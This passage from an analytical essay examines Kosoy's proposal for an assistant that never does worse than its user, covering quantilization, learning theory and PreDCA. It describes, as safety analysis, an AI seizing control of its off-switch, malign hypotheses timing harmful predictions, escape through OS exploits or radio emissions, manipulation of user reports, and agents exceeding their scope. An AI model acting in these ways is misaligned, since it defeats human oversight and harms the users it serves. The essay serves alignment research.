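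This supports the general plan of taking small steps with a test before each one, but the researcher's case differs in two important ways. Kakade and Langford let the learner restart repeatedly from situations drawn from a chosen distribution, which they call a much stronger assumption than having only "irreversible" experience along a single path. The researcher has one month and one application, so the assistant cannot repeat an afternoon a thousand times to measure its effect and has to rely on her opinion of it.

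The guarantee is also hard to keep in large systems. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* already allows for rough estimates, but *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that conservative policy iteration still had no version that keeps the guarantee at each step when using function approximation. Function approximation means estimating values with a general formula, such as a neural network, instead of storing a separate value for each situation. Any practical assistant would have to use it, and errors in the estimates can make a policy swing back and forth or get steadily worse.

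### Moving the reference in language-model training

After each update, conservative policy iteration takes the improved policy as its new starting point. The usual KL penalty for language models is measured from a fixed reference, normally the model from before this stage of training. Some developers now similarly use a reference reset, which replaces the reference with the latest version of the model. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) describes a hard version, which copies the current model into the reference at set intervals, and a soft version, which repeatedly blends some of the current model into it.

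Resets compound in much the same way as maneuvers. For a reward r and a penalty of strength β, the ideal model after one round multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. After i rounds with resets, the multiplier is exp(ir/β). If one round multiplies the odds of a good response over a poor one by ten, ten rounds multiply them by ten billion. In principle, a single round with a penalty i times weaker would give the same model.

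*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resets with a schedule that keeps the original reference but weakens the penalty over time. Both have the same ideal model at each stage, but in practice resets did better than the schedule, which did better than a constant penalty. The paper's explanation is that resets, unlike the schedule, keep each round close to the region where the reward model was found to be accurate in the previous round. This is encouraging for Kosoy's loop, which also moves in short steps and checks the user's opinion after each one instead of relying on a forecast about a distant situation.

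*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains another advantage of resets. In one constructed problem, the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. Under a standard training method, the average reward rises steadily, but the best response at first becomes exponentially rarer, and training then takes exponentially long to recover it. A weak penalty for moving away from the starting model does not prevent this, and a strong one keeps the model from improving enough. Repeated resets with a strong penalty avoid both problems and, for a simplified class of models, reach nearly the best possible reward through a series of local improvements.

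This result is also a concern for an assistant that optimizes users' reports. The theorem takes the reward as given, so reaching the maximum reward counts as success, but a user might give the highest report because of a forged letter or a long campaign of flattery. Taking small steps does not by itself keep a system away from such a maximum, and may be an efficient way to reach it.

Kosoy's loop has a protection that is missing when a language model's reference is reset. After the first reset, the reference is a product of optimization, and its distance from human behaviour has no fixed limit. In the loop, the baseline is always what the user would do in her present situation. If that situation is strange, she may become cautious, ask a colleague or start again, and the assistant then has to choose from those more cautious courses. The protection depends on her noticing that something is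 strange.

### What the user would never play

Kosoy uses chess to show how far the loop could go. In each round, the assistant finds a few moves that lead to a position the player considers good but would have needed luck to reach. Over a whole game, this produces much stronger play than the player's own. The commenter who objected about the stars similarly found it plausible that an engine could make only moves a certain group of people recognize as good, yet play better than any of them.

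However, the assistant can't take her through positions she thinks are bad. Suppose she could win by giving up her queen, but the benefit appears only after twelve moves and she can see only three moves ahead. A three-move maneuver would end with the queen gone and no benefit she could see. Her report would drop sharply, so the assistant would not choose it. A twelve-move maneuver would end in a position she recognizes as winning, but she might easily lose a game within twelve moves, which makes ε larger. For this longer maneuver, she would also have to be reasonably likely to play the whole sequence herself.

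The loop can therefore stop at a position that no short maneuver improves, even though a much better position exists. Conservative policy iteration has the same weakness. Kakade and Langford bound how far its final policy can fall short of the best one, but the bound is looser the more often the best policy visits some situations compared with the final policy. It guarantees almost nothing if the learner practically never reaches the positions that follow a queen sacrifice.

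Kosoy concedes that such an assistant would play worse than an AI that simply tried to win, and that it might not be competitive with an unconstrained, unaligned AI, though she thinks it might still be good enough. She also suggests that an assistant that could assume its user is roughly rational might find strategies that follow the Hippocratic principle and work better than quantilization.

The best available play is better than the best human judgment. Huang and colleagues list superhuman performance in strategic games among the successes of reinforcement learning, and note that reward feedback lets a system improve beyond the available human demonstrations. An assistant restricted to its user's evaluations would probably pass over a move like AlphaGo's Move 37.

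How much this matters depends on the opponent. The researcher competes with other applicants for a grant, and a clear improvement on her own work may be enough. Kosoy had in mind the task of building a defence against hostile AI, which can make moves that the user would rate as bad, while the assistant can respond only with moves whose results the user would rate as good.

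## Whether the predictions and the machine can be trusted

The loop depends on predictions of what the researcher would do over the next hour if left alone, and what she would report after each way of spending that hour. Even a perfectly calibrated user is at risk if these predictions are wrong, or if the machine that makes them can affect the world other than through the keyboard.

### How much error the loop can absorb

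The assistant quantilizes its model of the user, which may differ from the user herself. Let δ be the most by which the model overstates the probability of any group of courses, and m the most by which it overstates her average report. If her own short-term risk is ε, the model may give harmful courses a total probability of up to ε + δ, and quantilization can multiply this by 1/φ. With M(φ) as the predicted average report, the earlier guarantee becomes:

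$$\text{true chance after the maneuver}\;\ge\;M(\varphi)-m-\frac{\varepsilon+\delta}{\varphi}$$

An error in the model therefore counts in the same way as extra risk. Take the researcher who starts with a 20 percent chance, whose report after one day would range evenly from 10 to 30 percent, and whose own daily risk is 0.1 percent. If the assistant predicts her reports perfectly, so that m is zero, the results are:

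| Model error, δ | φ | Largest possible loss | Guaranteed chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 point | 28% |
| 0.5 points | 10% | 6 points | 23% |
| 1 point | 10% | 11 points | 18% |
| 1 point | 33% | 3.3 points | 23.4% |

With an error of one point, strong selection could leave her worse off, but gentler selection still guarantees a gain.

The requirement is far stricter for a whole month, because ε and δ together must stay within the hourly limit of 1 in 160,000 that keeps the month's total risk of corruption below 1 percent. No record of her behaviour could establish this, since she would have to work about 480,000 hours, or 240 years full-time, without a single harmful act to support the claim with 95 percent confidence. The limit on the error has to come from a theorem about how the assistant learns.

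### When the truth is not on the list

Many such theorems concern a Bayesian learner, which, like Kosoy's 2019 assistant, adjusts the probabilities of a list of hypotheses as evidence comes in. The theorems usually assume *realizability*, which means that the true hypothesis is on the list and starts with a nonzero probability. Under this assumption, the learner becomes almost certain of the true hypothesis as evidence accumulates. Kosoy's 2019 proof relies on this assumption, as does the guarantee for Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator.

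A learner can become confident in a false hypothesis if the true one is not among those it considers. Suppose the researcher always reads her e-mail first on ordinary mornings and never when a deadline is near. The assistant considers only two hypotheses, which it starts out treating as equally likely: each morning she reads her e-mail first with a probability of either 30 percent or 70 percent. Over 100 mornings, she reads it first on 52. Each of those mornings multiplies the odds in favour of the 70 percent hypothesis by 7/3, and each of the other 48 divides them by the same amount, so the odds end up at about 30 to 1. The assistant is now 97 percent sure of a false hypothesis. On the next deadline morning, it will give a probability of nearly 70 percent to her reading e-mail first, which she never does near a deadline. If the count had been 48, it would have been just as sure of the other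 hypothesis.

No list can contain a complete description of the real world, though a better list would solve this example. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (Byrnes) points out that such a description would cover every atom, including those in the computer that runs the assistant, so the assistant would have to contain a model of itself. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) adds that a practical learner can only use hypotheses it has enough computing power to evaluate, and a full description of the world would require too much. The problem is harder still when the world contains other minds. If Alice simulates Bob while Bob is simulating Alice, the simulation never ends. A similar circle arises when an assistant predicts a researcher who is trying to guess what it will do next.

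Efficient learning methods with guarantees exist, but Kosoy considers the models they can learn too simple for the real world. These are typically Markov decision processes with few states. The methods also require that every mistake be reversible. Without that condition, even approximating the best strategy is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no efficient method to work in every case. Delegation uses the user's knowledge to avoid irreversible mistakes, but it doesn't ensure that the true model of the world is among the hypotheses the machine considers.

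The user may be easier to model than the world. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a running collection of her short posts, suggests that with enough computing power a human mind could be realizable for a learner even though the world is not. The learner could then imitate a person's reasoning about things it could not model directly. But the person's behaviour also depends on events around her, and the learner needs enough data to average these out. Kosoy expects longer stretches of coherent behaviour to require more data to imitate. This is another reason to keep maneuvers short, though short maneuvers help more with predicting what the researcher will do than whether her colleague will answer.

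### Hypotheses that leave questions open

People often use hypotheses that cover only part of the world. In Byrnes's example, the law of conservation of energy does not predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and scientists do not consider this a flaw in the law. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, lets a learning system use such partial hypotheses.

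An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is one probability distribution over everything the learner might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of distributions, meaning that any blend of two distributions in the set is also in the set. In Kosoy's example, the world is an endless sequence of zeros and ones, and the hypothesis is that every odd-numbered digit is zero. The set contains every distribution in which this is so, and the hypothesis can still be true whatever pattern the even-numbered digits follow, including one that no computer could produce.

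The learner judges an action by its worst average result over the set. Suppose the assistant knows only that the former colleague has between a 20 and a 70 percent chance of answering a letter. An answer would raise the researcher's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, while silence would lower it by 1 point because of the lost time. The worst average is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so the letter is worth writing. If the chance of an answer could be as low as 5 percent, the worst average would be a loss of 0.45 points, and the assistant would leave the decision to her.

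In the e-mail example, a partial hypothesis could describe ordinary mornings and make no predictions about deadline mornings. The assistant would then have no false confidence about deadline mornings, but it would also have little basis for acting during them. If its hypotheses leave out too many situations, it will delegate nearly everything.

Byrnes prefers an approach modelled on prediction markets, where many specialized traders each bet only on the subjects they know. He thinks this is closer to how the brain works, and worries that infra-Bayesianism may need too much computation. Kosoy sees no reason to expect it to need more than the market approach, and says that efficient algorithms exist for some simple cases. Her main objection is that the markets only forecast, and it is unclear how to apply them to a system that acts. This objection seems weaker for the timeline loop, where forecasting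 is separate and a simple quantilizer chooses the action.

Kosoy and Appel have since worked on regret bounds for decision-making in which each model assigns a convex set of distributions to each decision. Another of Kosoy's papers studies a learner that may give several answers at once and counts as correct if at least one is right and none is predictably wrong. Both concern learners that know only part of the truth, which is what the loop needs. But the results are general theorems and don't give a value of δ for a particular person at a keyboard.

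### Whether a good predictor has to plan

Byrnes accepts that the system would be safe if both predictions were accurate enough and it had only the intended output. His doubts are about the program that makes the predictions.

To be useful, this program has to predict the results of an action better than the user can. Suppose she is about to type a new idea into an essay on AI alignment. To predict how she will feel about the idea an hour later, the program must already have generated it and worked out its implications. Byrnes doubts that a program could do this just by adjusting the probabilities on a list of hypotheses.

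He compares inventing concepts to playing a video game. There are many possible moves, such as looking for an analogy or testing whether a pattern holds more generally. Each move opens up others, and the player often learns only much later which moves were good. He argues that the only reliable method is to try different lines of thought and learn from experience which ones are useful. He calls this "RL-on-thoughts", meaning reinforcement learning that rewards the system for changes to its own picture of the world.

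Such a program would need to set subgoals and make plans. Byrnes imagines one that is trying to help the inventor of a microscope. It might notice a possible link between lenses and an area of mathematics, decide to study that area, and reread a linear algebra textbook because it expects this to help. It would also learn which of its own habits of thought work best. A program that plans to improve its understanding could work out that it will understand more if nobody can switch it off. Byrnes thinks that by default it would then look for a way to take control of its off-switch.

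This is a form of *inner misalignment*, in which a system trained for one objective pursues another. Byrnes describes two ways it can arise. In the first, a planner that nobody designed emerges inside a neural network during training, and its goal may only roughly match the training objective. Evolution similarly selected people for having descendants, yet people use contraceptives. In the second, programmers build the planner deliberately but fail to connect its goal to the right concept in its learned world-model.

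Byrnes concludes that nobody can prove a regret bound for such a program without first dealing with its goals. If the program performs well only when some special feature keeps its goals in place, anyone proving the bound would have to discuss that feature explicitly, because no proof can cover versions without it. The proofs he has seen, including Kosoy's, look like ordinary statistics and contain nothing about such problems. Delegation doesn't help either, because the assistant copies what the user does, not how she comes to understand the world.

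Kosoy agrees that the predictor would need something like RL-on-thoughts. She is trying to formalize it as "Turing RL", in which an agent can use an external computer and learns which programs are worth running. She says her approach specifies the performance that any algorithm must achieve, and doesn't assume a simple kind of algorithm. She also claims that any true reinforcement learner must satisfy some regret bound, including those built from neural networks, although nobody yet knows how to state the bound for most of them.

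Her comparison with cryptography supports this approach, because a proof that a protocol is secure covers even attacks that nobody has thought of. But she acknowledges in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that a provably secure protocol doesn't help someone who uses a birthday as a password. A proof reduces the problem to checking its assumptions, which people still have to do.

Byrnes claims that Kosoy's framework has no room for inner misalignment. Kosoy answers that it appears there as malign hypotheses in the prior. A malign hypothesis makes good predictions until a bad one would serve some purpose, much like the twin hypotheses that Cohen and colleagues describe. The bad prediction can come in a situation that never arose in training, or it can come at random. A hypothesis that makes a harmful prediction at random, on average once in 100,000 times, has only a 1 percent chance of being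 caught in 1,000 training predictions, but it's almost certain to make at least one harmful prediction in the next million.

Kosoy classifies AI systems by the attacks they are vulnerable to, and gives systems that learn to imitate people as an example of a type vulnerable to such hypotheses. The assistant's model of its user is a system of this type. The cautious imitator offers some protection, but only if realizability or a substitute for it holds.

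Byrnes has made a plausible case that a useful predictor must plan, and Kosoy does not contest this. Byrnes has not shown that a regret bound is impossible. His point about special features is sound, but a proof that excludes malign hypotheses might itself be a feature that deals with the problem explicitly, as he asks. Kosoy has shown why a strong enough bound would make the intended output trustworthy, whatever goes on inside the predictor, but she has not proved such a bound for a predictor that plans, has limited computing power and faces a world too complex for the hypotheses on its list to describe.

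The bound would also have to cover rare errors. An average error of 0.1 points over 1,000 maneuvers could mean that 999 predictions were perfect and one was completely wrong. That error would matter little if it fell at random in an unimportant hour, but a malign hypothesis could produce it in the hour when the researcher is about to submit.

### Harm that bypasses the keyboard

A predictor that plans could also affect the world other than through its predictions. It might exploit a fault in the operating system to send messages over the internet, or use the computer's memory chips to emit radio signals. Kosoy calls these routes non-Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of the mind from the physical world, because a theorem about an agent's outputs assumes the agent is separate from its hardware.

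The Hippocratic principle compares what the assistant types with what the user would have typed, so it doesn't cover effects the assistant has in other ways. Even an assistant that delegates every step to the user is harmless only if running its predictor has no other effects. Quantilization likewise limits only the actions the quantilizer selects.

Kosoy's main proposed remedy is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. The predictor would run in encrypted form, and only its final output would be decrypted. Its computations could still include a plan to send a radio signal, but it couldn't produce a chosen pattern in the hardware, because the physical pattern would depend on a key it doesn't have. However, encrypted computation is extremely slow. Encryption also leaves the intended output as dangerous as before, so the loop would still need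 its other protections.

Kosoy has also suggested applying quantilization to the programs an agent runs on an external computer, and giving the agent a well-informed prior about their side effects. Most programs don't break into the computer they run on, and an agent that treated them all as dangerous would get nothing done. But if it treated them all as safe, it might run a dangerous one. She hopes designers can find a workable balance, and expects this to be easier the better they secure the system by ordinary means.

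Byrnes considers the intended output the harder part of the problem and does not object to her treatment of the other routes. The 2026 incident reports of AI agents acting outside their permitted scope imply that a guarantee about intended outputs provides little protection unless engineers also secure the machine and its connections.

### Assistants that only give advice

Many assistants recommend actions and leave the user to carry them out. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows that even correct advice can leave the user worse off than no advice, so being able to ignore bad advice is not enough to keep them safe.

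In one example, a user first chooses between left and right. Going left is worth 0.5 points overall. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 point and left loses 1. An inexperienced user working alone goes left. If she reached the second choice, she would pick at random.

The best strategy is to go right twice, so the assistant recommends that. Suppose she follows each piece of advice with probability α and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. With probability 1 − α, she goes left and gets 0.5. With probability α, she goes right, and at the second choice she either follows the advice again and gets 1 point or picks at random and averages zero. Her expected result is:

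$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2}+\alpha^2$$

This is better than 0.5 only if α is above one half. If she follows a quarter of the advice, she averages about 0.44, because the assistant leads her to a place where she needs its help and she then usually ignores it.

The solution is to plan for how the user will actually behave. If the assistant knows her policy and how likely she is to accept each suggestion, and neither changes over time, the best advice under Dieckow and Murena's method never leaves her worse off on average than working alone, whatever situation she starts from. In every situation, at least one action is as good as her average choice, so the assistant can suggest that action without making her worse off on average. If she declines, she does what she would have done anyway. Like Kosoy's similar guarantee, this one depends on an accurate model of the user, but it also assumes that the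 assistant knows what counts as success and that advice can't change what she believes or wants.

Dieckow and Murena tested the method without human participants. On a simple grid, a simulated user tried to reach a target but was drawn to some landmarks and repelled by others. Across 20 random sets of preferences, advice that allowed for the user's habits gave better and more consistent results than advice that ignored them, especially when the user seldom followed it. Results dropped most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would follow its advice. In a specially designed environment, an assistant that had to learn the user's habits while advising did about as well as one that already knew them, at least when the user accepted no more than 30 percent of its suggestions. In another test, each suggestion could make the user less willing to accept later ones, and the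 assistant learned to save its advice for critical moments.

An assistant that only gives advice could still use quantilization to choose which course to recommend. If φ is 10 percent and a user follows half of the advice, regardless of what it recommends, she would take any given course at most 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as often as she would alone. Both the possible harm and the possible benefit are smaller than if the assistant acted for her.

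But this limit covers only the actions she takes, and the advice also affects her. As with a rebuttal, her own behaviour provides no baseline for the wording of a recommendation, and persuasive wording might change her report without improving her prospects. An adviser that only named an action would be easier to trust than one that argued for it.

### Kosoy's later proposals

Kosoy's later work relies less on the user's reports. Her protocol PreDCA ("precursor detection, classification and assistance") is meant to identify the people an AI should serve and work out what they value. It uses infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory whose hypotheses describe the universe itself instead of one agent's view of it. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022) is an interview with her about this theory and its bearing on malign priors.

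The theory is meant to take a hypothesis about the universe and determine which programs are running, which of them are agents and what those agents want. The AI then looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. It discards any hypothesis that includes a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, because such a hypothesis probably describes a simulation run by something hostile. In the remaining hypotheses, the AI identifies its human precursors and acts on a combination of their values.

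This would remove the motive for manipulating the user, because the AI serves people as they were before it existed and gains nothing by changing what they want afterwards. In the timeline loop, however, a manipulated report still looks like success.

Kosoy acknowledges serious gaps in the protocol. The definition of a precursor may have flaws, and she had no concrete plan for building a reliable way to tell humans from other precursors. Once the AI was sure of its users' values, it would also defer to the users only as far as those values required. She suggests combining the protocol with the 2021 Hippocratic principle to prevent catastrophic mistakes that the AI might make from ignorance. The principle could therefore remain in use even if the loop she designed to illustrate it is dropped.

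In a later note to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, she calls PreDCA the most promising direction she knows. She thinks the strongest objection to the underlying theory is its monotonicity principle. Roughly, an agent under this principle can never prefer that a program not run, although people clearly want some things not to happen. By 2023 she had renamed the protocol *physicalist superimitation* and still described it as hypothetical. In a later note to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she adds that there are still more open problems ready for work than researchers.

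Kosoy calls the 2021 loop a "feasibility proof", meaning an example of how an assistant could satisfy the Hippocratic principle and still be useful. No full proof or implementation of the whole loop seems to have become widely known since then, though one may exist. A full proof would have to combine a limit on prediction errors, the gain condition and the argument for repetition, and hold in a world that the assistant can only partly model.

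### What each assumption supports

| Assumption about the assistant | What it supports | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Its model of the user's conduct has a known, small error | The limit on the risk of corruption, (ε + δ)/φ | The assistant may often do things that the user would never do |
| It predicts her later reports to within a known error | The calculation that a maneuver brings a gain | It may act when it should delegate |
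| The truth is among its hypotheses, or a partial hypothesis covers it | Theorems that its errors shrink as it learns | It may become confident in a false model |
| No malign hypothesis or misaligned planner controls its predictions | Accurate predictions in new and important situations | Errors may come when they do the most damage |
| It affects the world only through its intended output | The do-no-worse guarantee, even for an assistant that always delegates | It may cause harm that the guarantee doesn't cover |
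| It takes only actions that the user could take herself | The comparison with her baseline policy | Nothing limits the influence of its words, as with an adviser |
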